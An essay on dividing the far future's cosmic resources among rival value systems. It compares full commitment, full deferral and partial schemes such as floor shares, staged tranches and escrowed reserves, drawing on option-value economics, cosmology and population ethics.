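# Staged, Partial and Escrowed Commitments of the Far Future's Resources

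## What is being divided, and why look for something between deciding now and waiting?

Proposals for dividing the far future's resources concern the matter and energy beyond Earth that people, or machines acting for them, could one day use. They would start with the solar system, then move on to other stars and later other galaxies. Nobody owns most of this matter and energy, and nobody can reach it yet. But a small group of philosophers and AI forecasters thinks that the question of who gets what could arise within decades, and that the first answer could last as long as civilisation does.

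Proposals for dividing the far future's resources differ over when to decide who gets what. The parties would be value systems, meaning moral, religious or personal outlooks on what resources are for, and the people who hold them. Under full commitment, rival value systems would divide everything now, for good, while under full deferral they would divide nothing until they had reflected more and made a later decision. Partial schemes settle part of the division early and hold back the remaining resources, often in escrow, where no one can use them until stated conditions are met.

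### The resources, and how soon anyone could reach them

The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses this figure to show how far one country or company could outgrow all others without going to war.

Other stars hold far more than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, count about 10 billion galaxies that probes could reach, with around 100 billion stars in each, or about 10^21 stars in total. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a figure of 10^22 star systems. The tenfold difference hardly matters here, because on either figure almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

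Sending probes there appears to take surprisingly little energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than a minute of the Sun's output. A simple calculation gives about 14 seconds, since each probe would have about 5.5 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy at that speed. This assumes perfect conversion of energy into motion and leaves out the energy needed to stop. The probes would carry only information and enough machinery to build an industry from local materials. They could reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years.

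MacAskill and Moorhouse think the machinery may not be centuries away, in which case all this can't safely wait. They estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI's growth barely affects the total while AI does a small part of the work, but once its part rivals the human part, the total starts to grow at something like AI's own rate. They then expect a century of technological progress in under ten years, which is the "intelligence explosion" of their title. The weakest step in the argument is the one from thinking to building. They expect slower gains wherever a field depends on slow or costly experiments, and interstellar probes look like such a field. Still, a fair chance of a short timetable is enough to justify planning, because Forethought expects perhaps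 a few years between people seeing that widespread settlement is coming and settlement itself.

### Why the first division might last

Conquest may not keep redrawing borders among the stars as it does on Earth. Forethought gives several reasons why the holder of a star system could fend off a much richer attacker: the enormous distances, the difficulty of hitting a target across light-years, protective dust clouds, and the defender's threat to destroy the prize. If that is right, whoever settles a system first keeps it, and any later trade starts from that division. This is a conjecture. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no canonical discussion of the question, and they note that popular portrayals of interstellar war favour the attacker.

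Like distance, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work, could make a division permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government could use AGI to make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AGI to enforce the text, give it power over police and military machines, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Two countries could do much the same with a treaty, provided each could verify the other's machines. Parties could also enforce an escrow's terms this way, which is one reason partial schemes are worth discussing.

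*On Owning Galaxies* disputes the assumption that present property rights will survive the arrival of far more capable AI and that people will soon trade company shares for galaxies, calling it unimaginative. On that view, a paper claim to a galaxy is worthless, even if the galaxy is held in escrow. Any scheme, early or late, needs someone who can make the strongest party comply.

### What happens if nobody decides

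Suppose that 100 galaxies are within reach and three value systems have an interest in them. Hedonists want to fill them with as much happiness as possible. A religious tradition wants room for communities that live by its law. Conservationists want most of nature to stay as it is.

Without an agreement, MacAskill expects something close to a rule he calls "seizers keepers", under which the first country, or even company, to grab the resources keeps them indefinitely. If the hedonists' backers launch well ahead of everyone else, the hedonists get 100 galaxies and the other two groups get none, whatever the merits of their views. Latecomers could not catch up, because their probes cannot outrun light either. In a closer race, Forethought suggests, groups would end up with territory roughly proportional to their power at the time of settlement. Existing law does little to prevent this. Forethought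 describes the United States as very permissive towards private extraction of space resources, and finds it unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space.

So full deferral cannot mean simply doing nothing. Somebody has to stop the launches.

### The case for deciding now

An early division removes most of the incentive to race. If the hedonists, the religious tradition and the conservationists know that they will hold 40, 35 and 25 galaxies no matter who builds the fastest probes, none of them gains much by being first, and each has something to lose from a war.

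Forethought makes a similar point about the United States and China sharing the proceeds of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every field. It argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected amount of pie is the same in both cases, so the preference rests on diminishing returns. If the value of a share *x* is √*x*, for instance, the sure 80% is worth 0.89 and the gamble 0.80. Most people's private wants probably have diminishing returns. But a hedonist who counts every happy mind equally values the hundredth galaxy as much as the first, so the gamble looks no worse than the sure thing. For such value systems, the argument has to rest on what fighting would destroy. If a contest would ruin 10 of the 100 galaxies, an 80% chance of the remainder is worth 72 galaxies, less than a guaranteed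 80.

Before anyone knows who will lead, each party has a reason to accept limits on the winner, because it might lose. Once the winner is known, it no longer needs a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore count power-sharing agreements among the things that are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. MacAskill also thinks the world probably won't choose to delay acquiring space resources. Without a delay, the practical alternative to an agreed division is for parties to take what they can.

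Advocates of division have noticed that early bargaining carries its own risk. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a group of forecasters wrote as a recommendation for governments, has a supplement on space governance. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critique of the scenario's ending, the supplement warns that people who expect resources to be divided by bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. An agreement constrains the powerful only if its terms do more than reflect who held power when it was made.

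### The case for waiting

*For A Deep Reflection* argues that present confidence is poor evidence that we have avoided serious moral error, because past societies also believed they had avoided it. If people had gone to the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. If the three value systems divide all 100 galaxies now, nothing will be left for a better outlook that somebody works out two centuries later.

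The mistake could be subtle. Totalism, a leading view in population ethics, measures a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views instead add up how far each person's welfare is above or below a threshold. Suppose the hedonists fill one galaxy with 10^20 minds, each with a welfare of 1, and the threshold is 2. A totalist would score that galaxy at plus 10^20, and a critical-level theorist would score it at minus 10^20.

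*For A Deep Reflection* goes further, claiming that following the wrong moral theory loses most of the available value. That depends on whether the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than ordinary good ones. Forethought reviews evidence ranging from reports of ecstatic experience to people's reluctance to risk a good life for a chance at a superb one, and recommends agnosticism. There is still a case for waiting without the stronger claim, but the benefits of waiting must then be weighed against those of an early peace and no longer vastly outweigh them.

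The best-known version of waiting is the long reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord described in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill has also promoted. Humanity would first make itself secure against threats to its long-term potential, then think through its values before taking irreversible steps. Ord did not mean this as an exact blueprint. MacAskill (2026) points out in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that the reflection need not be long, because superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking in little calendar time.

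Critics have raised problems with waiting besides the physical loss from leaving galaxies unused and the liberal objection to planning a civilisation's values collectively. Wei Dai, replying to MacAskill, observes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks resolving this would take a breakthrough in understanding philosophical method, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. Without one, the custodians of 100 galaxies could wait a very long time and never reach a verdict. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* worries instead that every step of reasoning may contain an error, so long reflection without experience goes astray, and thinks people should try things while they reflect. If that reader is right, a society that settles nothing misses some of the evidence it is waiting for.

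### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one example of viatopia, his term for a state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. More precisely, he counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society would qualify if it had a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless one, or if it were certain to reach an outcome half as good.

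Forethought names two candidates for viatopia, the long reflection and a "grand bargain" in which value systems split the universe's resources. The first is close to full deferral and the second to full commitment, but the definition also allows an arrangement that fixes some shares and leaves others open, if it meets the same standard. It is less clear whether anyone can tell in advance that it does. David Mathers, commenting on MacAskill's essay, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia.

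Provisional terms at least reduce the harm from getting the description wrong, and they may make agreement easier. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive agreements after five years, and those came into force four years later. Forethought argues that making the first terms temporary helped bring in countries other than the United States. However, a satellite network is a much smaller thing to bargain over than the far future's resources.

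### Three partial schemes

Guaranteed minimum shares give each value system something immediately and permanently. Suppose the hedonists, the religious tradition and the conservationists each receive a floor share of 10 galaxies. The other 70, the residual, go into escrow under a custodian, a person, institution or AI system that holds them and applies the release condition, which may be a date, a vote or a finding. If later reflection favours the hedonists, they might finish with 80 galaxies while the others keep 10 each. Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretopia", as MacAskill summarises it, gives this some support. It holds that, for most people, making sure the coming abundance arrives and getting some share of it matter much more than getting a larger share. The danger is that someone might seize the 70 unowned galaxies before the release condition is met.

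Staged release divides resources on a schedule. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the *AI 2040* supplement suggests dividing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The three value systems would then divide a first portion, or tranche, of 10 galaxies today, and could change the rule before dividing the next 10. A bad rule in the first round would spoil the division of 10 galaxies rather than 100. But without a guarantee, a value system that gets three galaxies in the first round may get none later, and *Contra* concedes that early winners could use their holdings to do better in the next round.

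The parties could also hold back particular regions as reserves. They might divide 80 galaxies now and keep 20 unused, either permanently or until a later judgment. Forethought asks how many star systems, if any, should become nature reserves, but doesn't answer the question. The conservationists would value 20 permanently untouched galaxies much as if they had received them, while the hedonists would count them as a loss because they could have been filled with happiness. Both sides may find a reserve easier to accept if it lasts only until a later judgment, since that judgment could still go either way.

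Very little has been written about these exact schemes, and nearly all of it is recent. Forethought called its own field "still embryonic" in August 2025. *AI 2040* appeared in July 2026, judging by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The critique that reports its staged division also offers a rival version, which the critic says took a few minutes' thinking. Most of the arguments for and against floor shares, tranches and reserves therefore have to come from economics, ethics and the law of trusts, where people developed them for much smaller resources.

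## What is gained by keeping the choice open, and what does waiting cost?

The economics of keeping a choice open began with decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered projects that would permanently damage a natural environment before anyone knew what it was worth. They concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict such projects to some extent. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in a paper on what he called the irreversibility effect.

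Two decades later, in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this kind of reasoning to firms. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes a firm deciding whether to build a widget factory. The firm can't recover the cost of the factory, and the price of widgets will either rise or fall next year and then stay at its new level. If the firm waits a year, it will know the price before it pays for the factory. Dixit and Pindyck compare its position to holding a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. Economists call this real-options reasoning because the option is on a real asset, such as a factory or a valley.

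In these models an action is irreversible if it takes away later choices. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the idea is poorly defined, because time runs one way, so any loss is in a sense irreversible. Waiting is irreversible in that sense too, since nobody can recover the starlight that empty galaxies give off while custodians deliberate. But after a thousand years of waiting, the custodians could still fill a galaxy with happy minds, hand it to a religious tradition or go on leaving it alone. Once the hedonists have filled it with happy minds, nobody could empty it again without killing those minds.

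### The two-period model

Fisher sets out the simplest version. A planner decides in the first period whether to develop a tract of land, and any development stays in place for the second period. The second-period benefit is *B*(1) with development and *B*(0) without it, and both depend on something unknown in the first period. If the planner holds off, they can choose again at the start of the second period, once the uncertainty is resolved.

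A planner who holds off and learns will pick whichever option turns out better, and can expect E[max{*B*(0), *B*(1)}], where E stands for the average over the possibilities. Another planner might hold off but take no account of the coming information. That planner would settle on the option with the better average and expect only max{E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]}. Quasi-option value is the difference:

quasi-option value = E[max{*B*(0), *B*(1)}] − max{E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]}

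The gain from keeping the choice open can't be negative, because choosing the better option case by case never does worse on average than sticking to one option throughout. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which concerns averages of convex functions. The gain doesn't depend on disliking risk, so a planner who cares only about averages has the same reason to wait.

OECD guidance on cost–benefit analysis gives three conditions for a positive quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. People arguing for a long reflection tend to focus on the first two, which are easy to establish. The opportunity to learn is much harder to establish, and a numerical example shows how much the quasi-option value depends on it.

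### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that permanently developing a region is worth +10 if moral view A is right and −8 if view B is right, and that leaving it empty is worth 0. The deciders think A is 60% likely to be right and B 40%. The expected value of developing now is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.

If they wait and find out for certain which view is right, they will develop only if A is right. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the quasi-option value is 3.2.

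Certainty about ethics is a lot to ask, so suppose instead that reflection produces a verdict, for A or for B, that is right 80% of the time. It correctly favours A with probability 0.48 and wrongly favours A with probability 0.08. Developing after a verdict for A adds 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 8 = 4.16 to the expected value. Developing after a verdict for B would add 0.12 × 10 − 0.32 × 8 = −1.36, so the deciders leave the region empty in that case. Waiting is therefore worth 4.16, and the quasi-option value falls to 1.36, which is the loss they avoid by leaving the region empty after a verdict for B.

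With a signal that is right 60% of the time, a verdict for B lowers the deciders' credence in A from 60% to 50%. They would still develop, because developing is worthwhile whenever that credence is above 44%. They have learned something, but it can't change their decision, so waiting is worth 2.8, the same as acting now. With these stakes, a signal has to be right more than about 65% of the time to be worth anything.

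A weak signal does no harm here because the deciders are free to ignore it, but it can do harm if an escrow's strict release condition obliges the custodian to follow it. If the custodian must follow the 60% signal, the region is worth 0.36 × 10 − 0.16 × 8 = 2.32, less than if everyone had gone ahead at the start.

Now suppose that developing early brings an extra benefit of 1 whichever view is right. Acting now is worth 3.8 and waiting for certainty is still worth 6. The quasi-option value remains 3.2, since it measures what the information adds for someone who has already decided to wait, but the deciders gain only 2.2 by waiting. Economists disagree about whether quasi-option value is the same as Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Fisher argues that the two are formally equivalent, while Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as two concepts. The example favours Traeger, because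 Dixit and Pindyck's measure compares the best plan with the best plan that ignores the chance to postpone, which gives 2.2. Fisher's equivalence holds only if someone who expected to learn nothing would also be content to wait. Under either measure, waiting is better if the quasi-option value exceeds the benefit lost by delaying.

The example also treats the choice as all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of the standard results need modifying when a planner can choose any level of development, as partial schemes allow. The example assumes, too, that knowledge arrives whether or not anyone develops anything. If the deciders could learn only by trying, they might develop a tenth of the region first. That tenth would be worth 0.28, and knowing for certain would make the remainder worth 5.4. The total of 5.68 is nearly as good as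 if the knowledge had arrived without any development, whereas under a ban on all development they would learn nothing.

### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

Waiting puts some matter permanently out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so at any given speed, a probe that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, and that this distance shrinks by about one light-year each year. Because volume scales with the cube of distance, the fraction of reachable volume lost each year is three times the fraction of distance lost, or roughly one part in 5 billion.

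In absolute terms, the loss from waiting is very large. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within the limit, twice as many as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for probes, and three of them become unreachable every year, which is thousands of stars a second. Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) is the best-known statement of what is lost through such delay, although Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed. Ord thinks the proportion of galaxies lost usually matters more than the number. If a year of delay improved what civilisation did with each galaxy by one part in 5 billion, the gain would outweigh the loss.

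The table applies Ord's estimates to the worked example, on the assumption that the stakes shrink in proportion to the galaxies lost and that delay has no other downside. Acting now is worth 2.8.

| Delay | Galaxies lost, according to Ord | Waiting for an 80% signal | Waiting for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 4.16 | 6.00 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 4.15 | 5.99 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 4.08 | 5.88 |
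| 1 billion years | 20% | 3.33 | 4.80 |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 0.83 | 1.20 |

On these assumptions, it would be worth waiting even a billion years for a signal that is right 80% of the time. Ten billion years would be too long to wait, even for certainty. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried everything out of reach except the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together.

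Speed matters far more than an early start, so launching early with slow probes could give up more than waiting for faster ones. Ord shows that the volume within reach is proportional to the cube of a probe's speed, so probes limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed. By the same rule, a civilisation that waited to launch at 99% of the speed of light instead of 50% would reach nearly eight times as many galaxies.

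These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion has a constant density. The model sets *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, at −1. When Ord wrote, measurements put it within about 10% of that. Any value from −1 to −1/3 would give similar results. Above −1/3, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a probe could reach, so the case for hurrying would weaken further. Below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation would have less time for everything, including reflection.

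Stars also burn while nobody uses them, but this too is a small loss if a later civilisation can exploit black holes. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. The loss would matter more to a civilisation that could only build solar collectors.

Spending ten thousand years on reflection, about twice as long as people have been writing, would lose us two parts in a million of the reachable universe. The serious harms of delay are therefore human ones, chiefly the risk that someone seizes the resources in the meantime and the losses to people whose values depend on using them soon.

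### Would a colder universe repay the wait?

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that waiting brings a physical gain, and calls the strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The argument starts from Landauer's limit, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures by running their steps reversibly, but they still need some to correct errors.

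The coldest surroundings available are the radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. This radiation cools as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor near 10^−30 degrees. A unit of energy would then allow about 10^30 times as many erasures as it does today. At that rate, the mass of the Earth alone, used then, would support more computing than the whole observable universe would if used today. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a more realistic machine would run at about 10^−8 degrees. The background will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, and the gain would be a factor of a few hundred million.

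Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the energy needed to erase a bit depends on where the disorder goes. Erasing a bit moves disorder, measured as entropy, from the computer into something else. They argue that Sandberg and his co-authors implicitly assume all of it goes into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of objects that could absorb it. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold one, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is (*S*max − *S*)/ln 2, where *S* is the entropy the bodies start with and *S*max is the most they could have with the same energy. This number doesn't depend on the background temperature, so nothing is gained by waiting for the background to cool.

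On this account, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. The reply is more convincing than the original paper because it identifies the assumption behind the enormous gain and explains why the present universe doesn't fit it. But Bennett and colleagues had to build their own model because the original paper did not specify one, and they warn that a more realistic treatment of the expanding background could undermine both arguments.

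Even if the aestivation argument were right, it would offer little support for full deferral, because the civilisation it describes delays spending but not settlement. It expands and secures its raw materials before going quiet. Sandberg and colleagues make one suggestion that bears on partial schemes. A civilisation may have to fix its settlement plan early and be unable to renegotiate it later, so if it is unsure of its own values, they think it may be rational to leave room for other theories of value, especially those that are easy to accommodate.

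### Would reflection bring people together?

If waiting loses so few physical resources, its value depends almost entirely on the quality of what we learn in the meantime. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the closely related question of whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely, although several considerations support it.

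People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them may not last once everyone has plenty of both. A life designed to maximise pleasure might resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and someone who thinks that welfare consists in satisfied preferences would see little value in it. Forethought compares people reflecting on morality to walkers who set out from one spot in different directions and are still close together after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles.

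The historical record is no easier to interpret. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved and, in many places, converged. But people today judge the past by standards that the same history gave them. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first or who won particular wars, and pressure can produce agreement without any new insight. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and its president attributed the change to a revelation. Progress has also depended heavily on victims who could protest. Chickens can't protest, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds could be a harder case, because their makers could design them never to complain.

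Superintelligent advisers might help more than anything in the historical record. They could settle factual disputes and expose plain errors of reasoning, and each person could have billions of simulated reflections run on their behalf. Forethought accepts that AI will probably come to reason about ethics better than any human, but doubts that people who start from different assumptions and trust different methods would reach the same conclusions. Many would also ask their advisers only how to advance the views they already hold, as politicians do now.

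Wealth has so far made people only weakly more generous, even though private wants might be expected to run out before altruistic ones. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return yields $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that return. Altruists could still come to own a larger share of resources over time, because they tend to save more for the future. But people with almost any values, including bad ones, can be patient, and the large decisions may come too soon for slow growth in the altruists' share to matter.

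Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of ethics. If moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, many will prefer not to learn something that would make them act against their own interests. If moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, people may learn the truth and do nothing about it. If moral realism is false, there is no obvious reason for people with different starting points to reach the same conclusion.

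This is a strong case against the convergence they describe, but that convergence would require people to agree on a great many details, since they think only a narrow range of futures captures most of the available value. An escrow can require much less agreement. Its custodians might need to know only whether a certain kind of digital mind can suffer, or whether one proposed use of a region is a grave mistake. In the worked example, waiting for a verdict that is right two times in three is already slightly better than acting now. So much of the case for waiting holds even if full agreement is doubtful, provided that the parties ask questions that reflection can answer.

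More troubling, people's values could get worse while they wait. Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift so far that its original aims fail, and Forethought imagines ideas so catchy that people who consider them are likely to adopt them permanently. The formula for quasi-option value leaves this out because it assumes that the people who choose later still want what the people who waited wanted. If they don't, waiting can be worse than acting, just as it is for a custodian who has to obey a poor signal.

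### What is there to learn if there are no moral facts?

Even if there are no moral facts, deciders can still gain from learning ordinary facts. If view A amounts to the claim that certain machines are conscious, finding out whether they are has the same value whether or not moral realism is true. Deciders can also gain from discovering contradictions in what they want.

Waiting might also be worthwhile if subjectivism is true, meaning that right and wrong depend in some way on a person's own attitudes. In the more sophisticated versions, they depend on what an idealised version of the person would prefer, perhaps after learning all the facts and thinking at length. People would then learn about themselves by reflecting. The hedonists might find that they care about more than pleasure, and be glad that they had not already filled a galaxy with it.

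That kind of learning may not lead everyone to the same verdict. Forethought argues that a moral view has many free parameters, which are settings that nothing outside the person fixes. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The process of idealising also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simplicity, or how far someone is willing to move from their present views. Subjectivists can't call one process objectively correct without accepting the kind of moral fact they reject.

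Suppose that three value systems share the region in the worked example, and that "right" now means whatever each would endorse after reflection. Each has a 60% chance of endorsing development, independently of the others, and values a developed region at +10 if it endorses development and −8 if it doesn't. Developing now is worth 2.8 to each of them. If they wait, learn exactly what they would endorse, and develop only if all three agree, the chance of agreement is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and waiting is worth only 2.16 to each. A majority vote would raise that to about 3.9, but each system would then risk being outvoted. If there were instead a single moral truth that all three could discover, waiting would be worth 6.

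Complete independence is an extreme assumption, since people share a biology and much of their history. The more correlated their reflections are, the closer the value of waiting is to 6. If their reflections diverge, there is less reason to postpone dividing the resources and more reason for the holders of each value system to postpone using their share. Those who care only about what happens in their own share could then keep the full benefit of learning without having to persuade anyone else. The benefit is smaller for those who object to what others do with their shares.

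## Who loses when the division is put off?

If the division were put off for 1,000 years, a patient hedonist would lose about one five-millionth of the reachable universe. People with other values could lose almost everything they care about in that time, even if nobody touched the resources. Full deferral therefore has losers, as full commitment does, though they lose in different ways.

### Outlooks that discount the future

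Some people think a benefit matters less the later it comes, even if it is certain to arrive. Economists call this pure time preference and measure it as a yearly rate. At 1% a year, a benefit *t* years away counts for e^(−0.01*t*) of the same benefit today. Over 1,000 years, that factor is e^−10, or about 0.000045. A 20% share of the resources received in 1,000 years is therefore worth about as much as a 0.0009% share received today, and a 1% share received today is worth about 1,100 times as much.

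Many people discount at least this steeply when their own money is at stake. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) cites work by Warner and Pleeter that found individual rates between 0 and 70% a year. But someone can be impatient about a pension without thinking that people born later matter less. *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) reports a more relevant survey, in which Elsey and Moss asked donors in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, about their time preference. Of the 377 respondents, 44% reported a rate of zero and 10% reported 5% a year or more. At 5%, receiving a fifth of all the stars in the reachable universe in 1,000 years is worth less than receiving one star today.

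Discounting can also be a considered moral view. Some philosophers argue, for instance, that we owe more to our close kin than to remote descendants. For anyone who discounts at 1% a year, the length of the delay matters far more than the size of the share. Cutting the wait from 1,000 years to 500 is as good as multiplying the share by 148.

### People now alive

Outlooks centred on people now alive lose when the division is put off, because those people die. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*. That is some 62 million a year. Unless medicine greatly extends lives, hardly anyone alive today will still be living in 120 years. A share that arrives in 1,000 years would then be worth nothing to today's people, even at a discount rate of zero.

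Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of existing people and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that basis, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date earlier still. For many cases, the paper recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls such acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65, so not everyone alive now gains from hurrying.

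Whoever is right about AI, the argument gives existing people little reason to hurry the division of galaxies. A comfortable life and cures for ageing don't require other galaxies, or even other stars. Delay would hurt people alive today mainly if it also kept them from using the solar system's resources.

### Groups that expect to lose power or members

The result of a bargain depends on how much power each party has and on what would happen without a deal. Forethought points out that both can change over time. Workers can threaten to strike today, but the threat will mean little once machines do their jobs. A group that spends freely will also fall behind one that saves. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year on it. The first reinvests all its earnings and the second reinvests half. After 200 years, the second group will own less than 1% of their combined wealth.

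Growing wealth can also make people harder to satisfy. Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation, picks the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. Forethought suggests that if people bargained this way now, many might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may want more resources without limit. A small group with ambitious plans for distant galaxies could then face much more competition for those galaxies.

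A tradition can lose some of its share even if its power never depended on wealth. Suppose 35% of people support the religious tradition now, but only 10% would after two centuries of open discussion. If the custodian then divides 100 galaxies in proportion to support, the tradition will get 10 instead of the 35 it would get today. Members who foresee this have a reason to reject deferral, even if they expect the discussion to be perfectly fair.

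### Views that reject open-ended revision

Some people object to deciding the division by reflection at all, whatever share they might get. Forethought suspects that most people today would dismiss the idea of reflecting on what is good as confused, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their more reflective self as alien and undesirable. In its example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner can suspect that, after years of earnest ethical reflection, they might no longer be able to justify giving the partner's interests any special importance, and still buy the present.

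A religious community may likewise think it has to keep revealed law whatever later argument concludes. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a secular counterpart, the "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values. A future run by AI successors might seem empty to people with this view, even after a great deal of moral reflection. Better odds in a later decision would not satisfy them, because they want some part of the future that no later decision can change.

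### Does losing the argument deserve compensation?

No one seems to have wronged a tradition that loses members through honest discussion. The people who left still count, and they now support something else. Similarly, a political party that loses a fair election has no claim to the seats it used to hold. Compensating a tradition for lost members would take resources from the outlooks those members chose, and would give people a reason to start new traditions just to be compensated.

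The case for compensation starts with the people who hold the view today. If they could have had 35 galaxies in an early division but agreed to wait so that everyone could learn more, others benefited from their agreement. Over two centuries, most of the people who changed their minds would be their descendants. Today's believers may also never have accepted reflection as a test of their beliefs. Anyone who trusts a process to find the truth, and expects it to count against a doctrine, should already be less confident in that doctrine. So committed believers who expect large numbers of people to abandon it probably doubt that the process leads to the truth. If subjectivism is true, there may be no neutral way to prove them wrong.

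These arguments support compensating people for what they gave up by agreeing to wait. They should keep that compensation whatever people conclude on reflection, and a guaranteed minimum share would ensure this. The arguments don't support insuring a doctrine against disbelief, so they don't justify restoring the full 35 galaxies once most of the members have left. The claim is weaker still for a group that could have demanded a large share only because it had the strongest army, since it had no right to that advantage.

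### Whom an early division harms

People who will hold views that nobody has thought of yet cannot ask for compensation. If the great powers of 1500 had divided the future among the moral outlooks of their day, today's hedonists would have received nothing, because Jeremy Bentham did not set out classical utilitarianism until the late eighteenth century. A list of parties drawn up today will probably have gaps that are obvious to later people, just as the flaws in past utopias, as MacAskill notes, are obvious to us.

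Supporters of a new outlook could still persuade people who already own galaxies, or buy galaxies from them. Full commitment does the most harm if it also fixes what owners may do with their shares, as a constitution enforced by AGI might. If owners stay free to change their minds, the harm is smaller, but the outlook's supporters will always need the consent of people whose claims predate it.

Beings who do not exist yet are in a worse position, because an early division could settle how others treat them. The clearest case is digital minds designed never to complain. If the division lets each owner do anything within their own galaxies, it may be too late to protect such minds by the time anyone understands what they are. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts "humanity forever" with the "worthy successor" idea, whose supporters think a great future has to be radically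 different from humanity today, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. Those beings can't take part in a division that happens before they exist.

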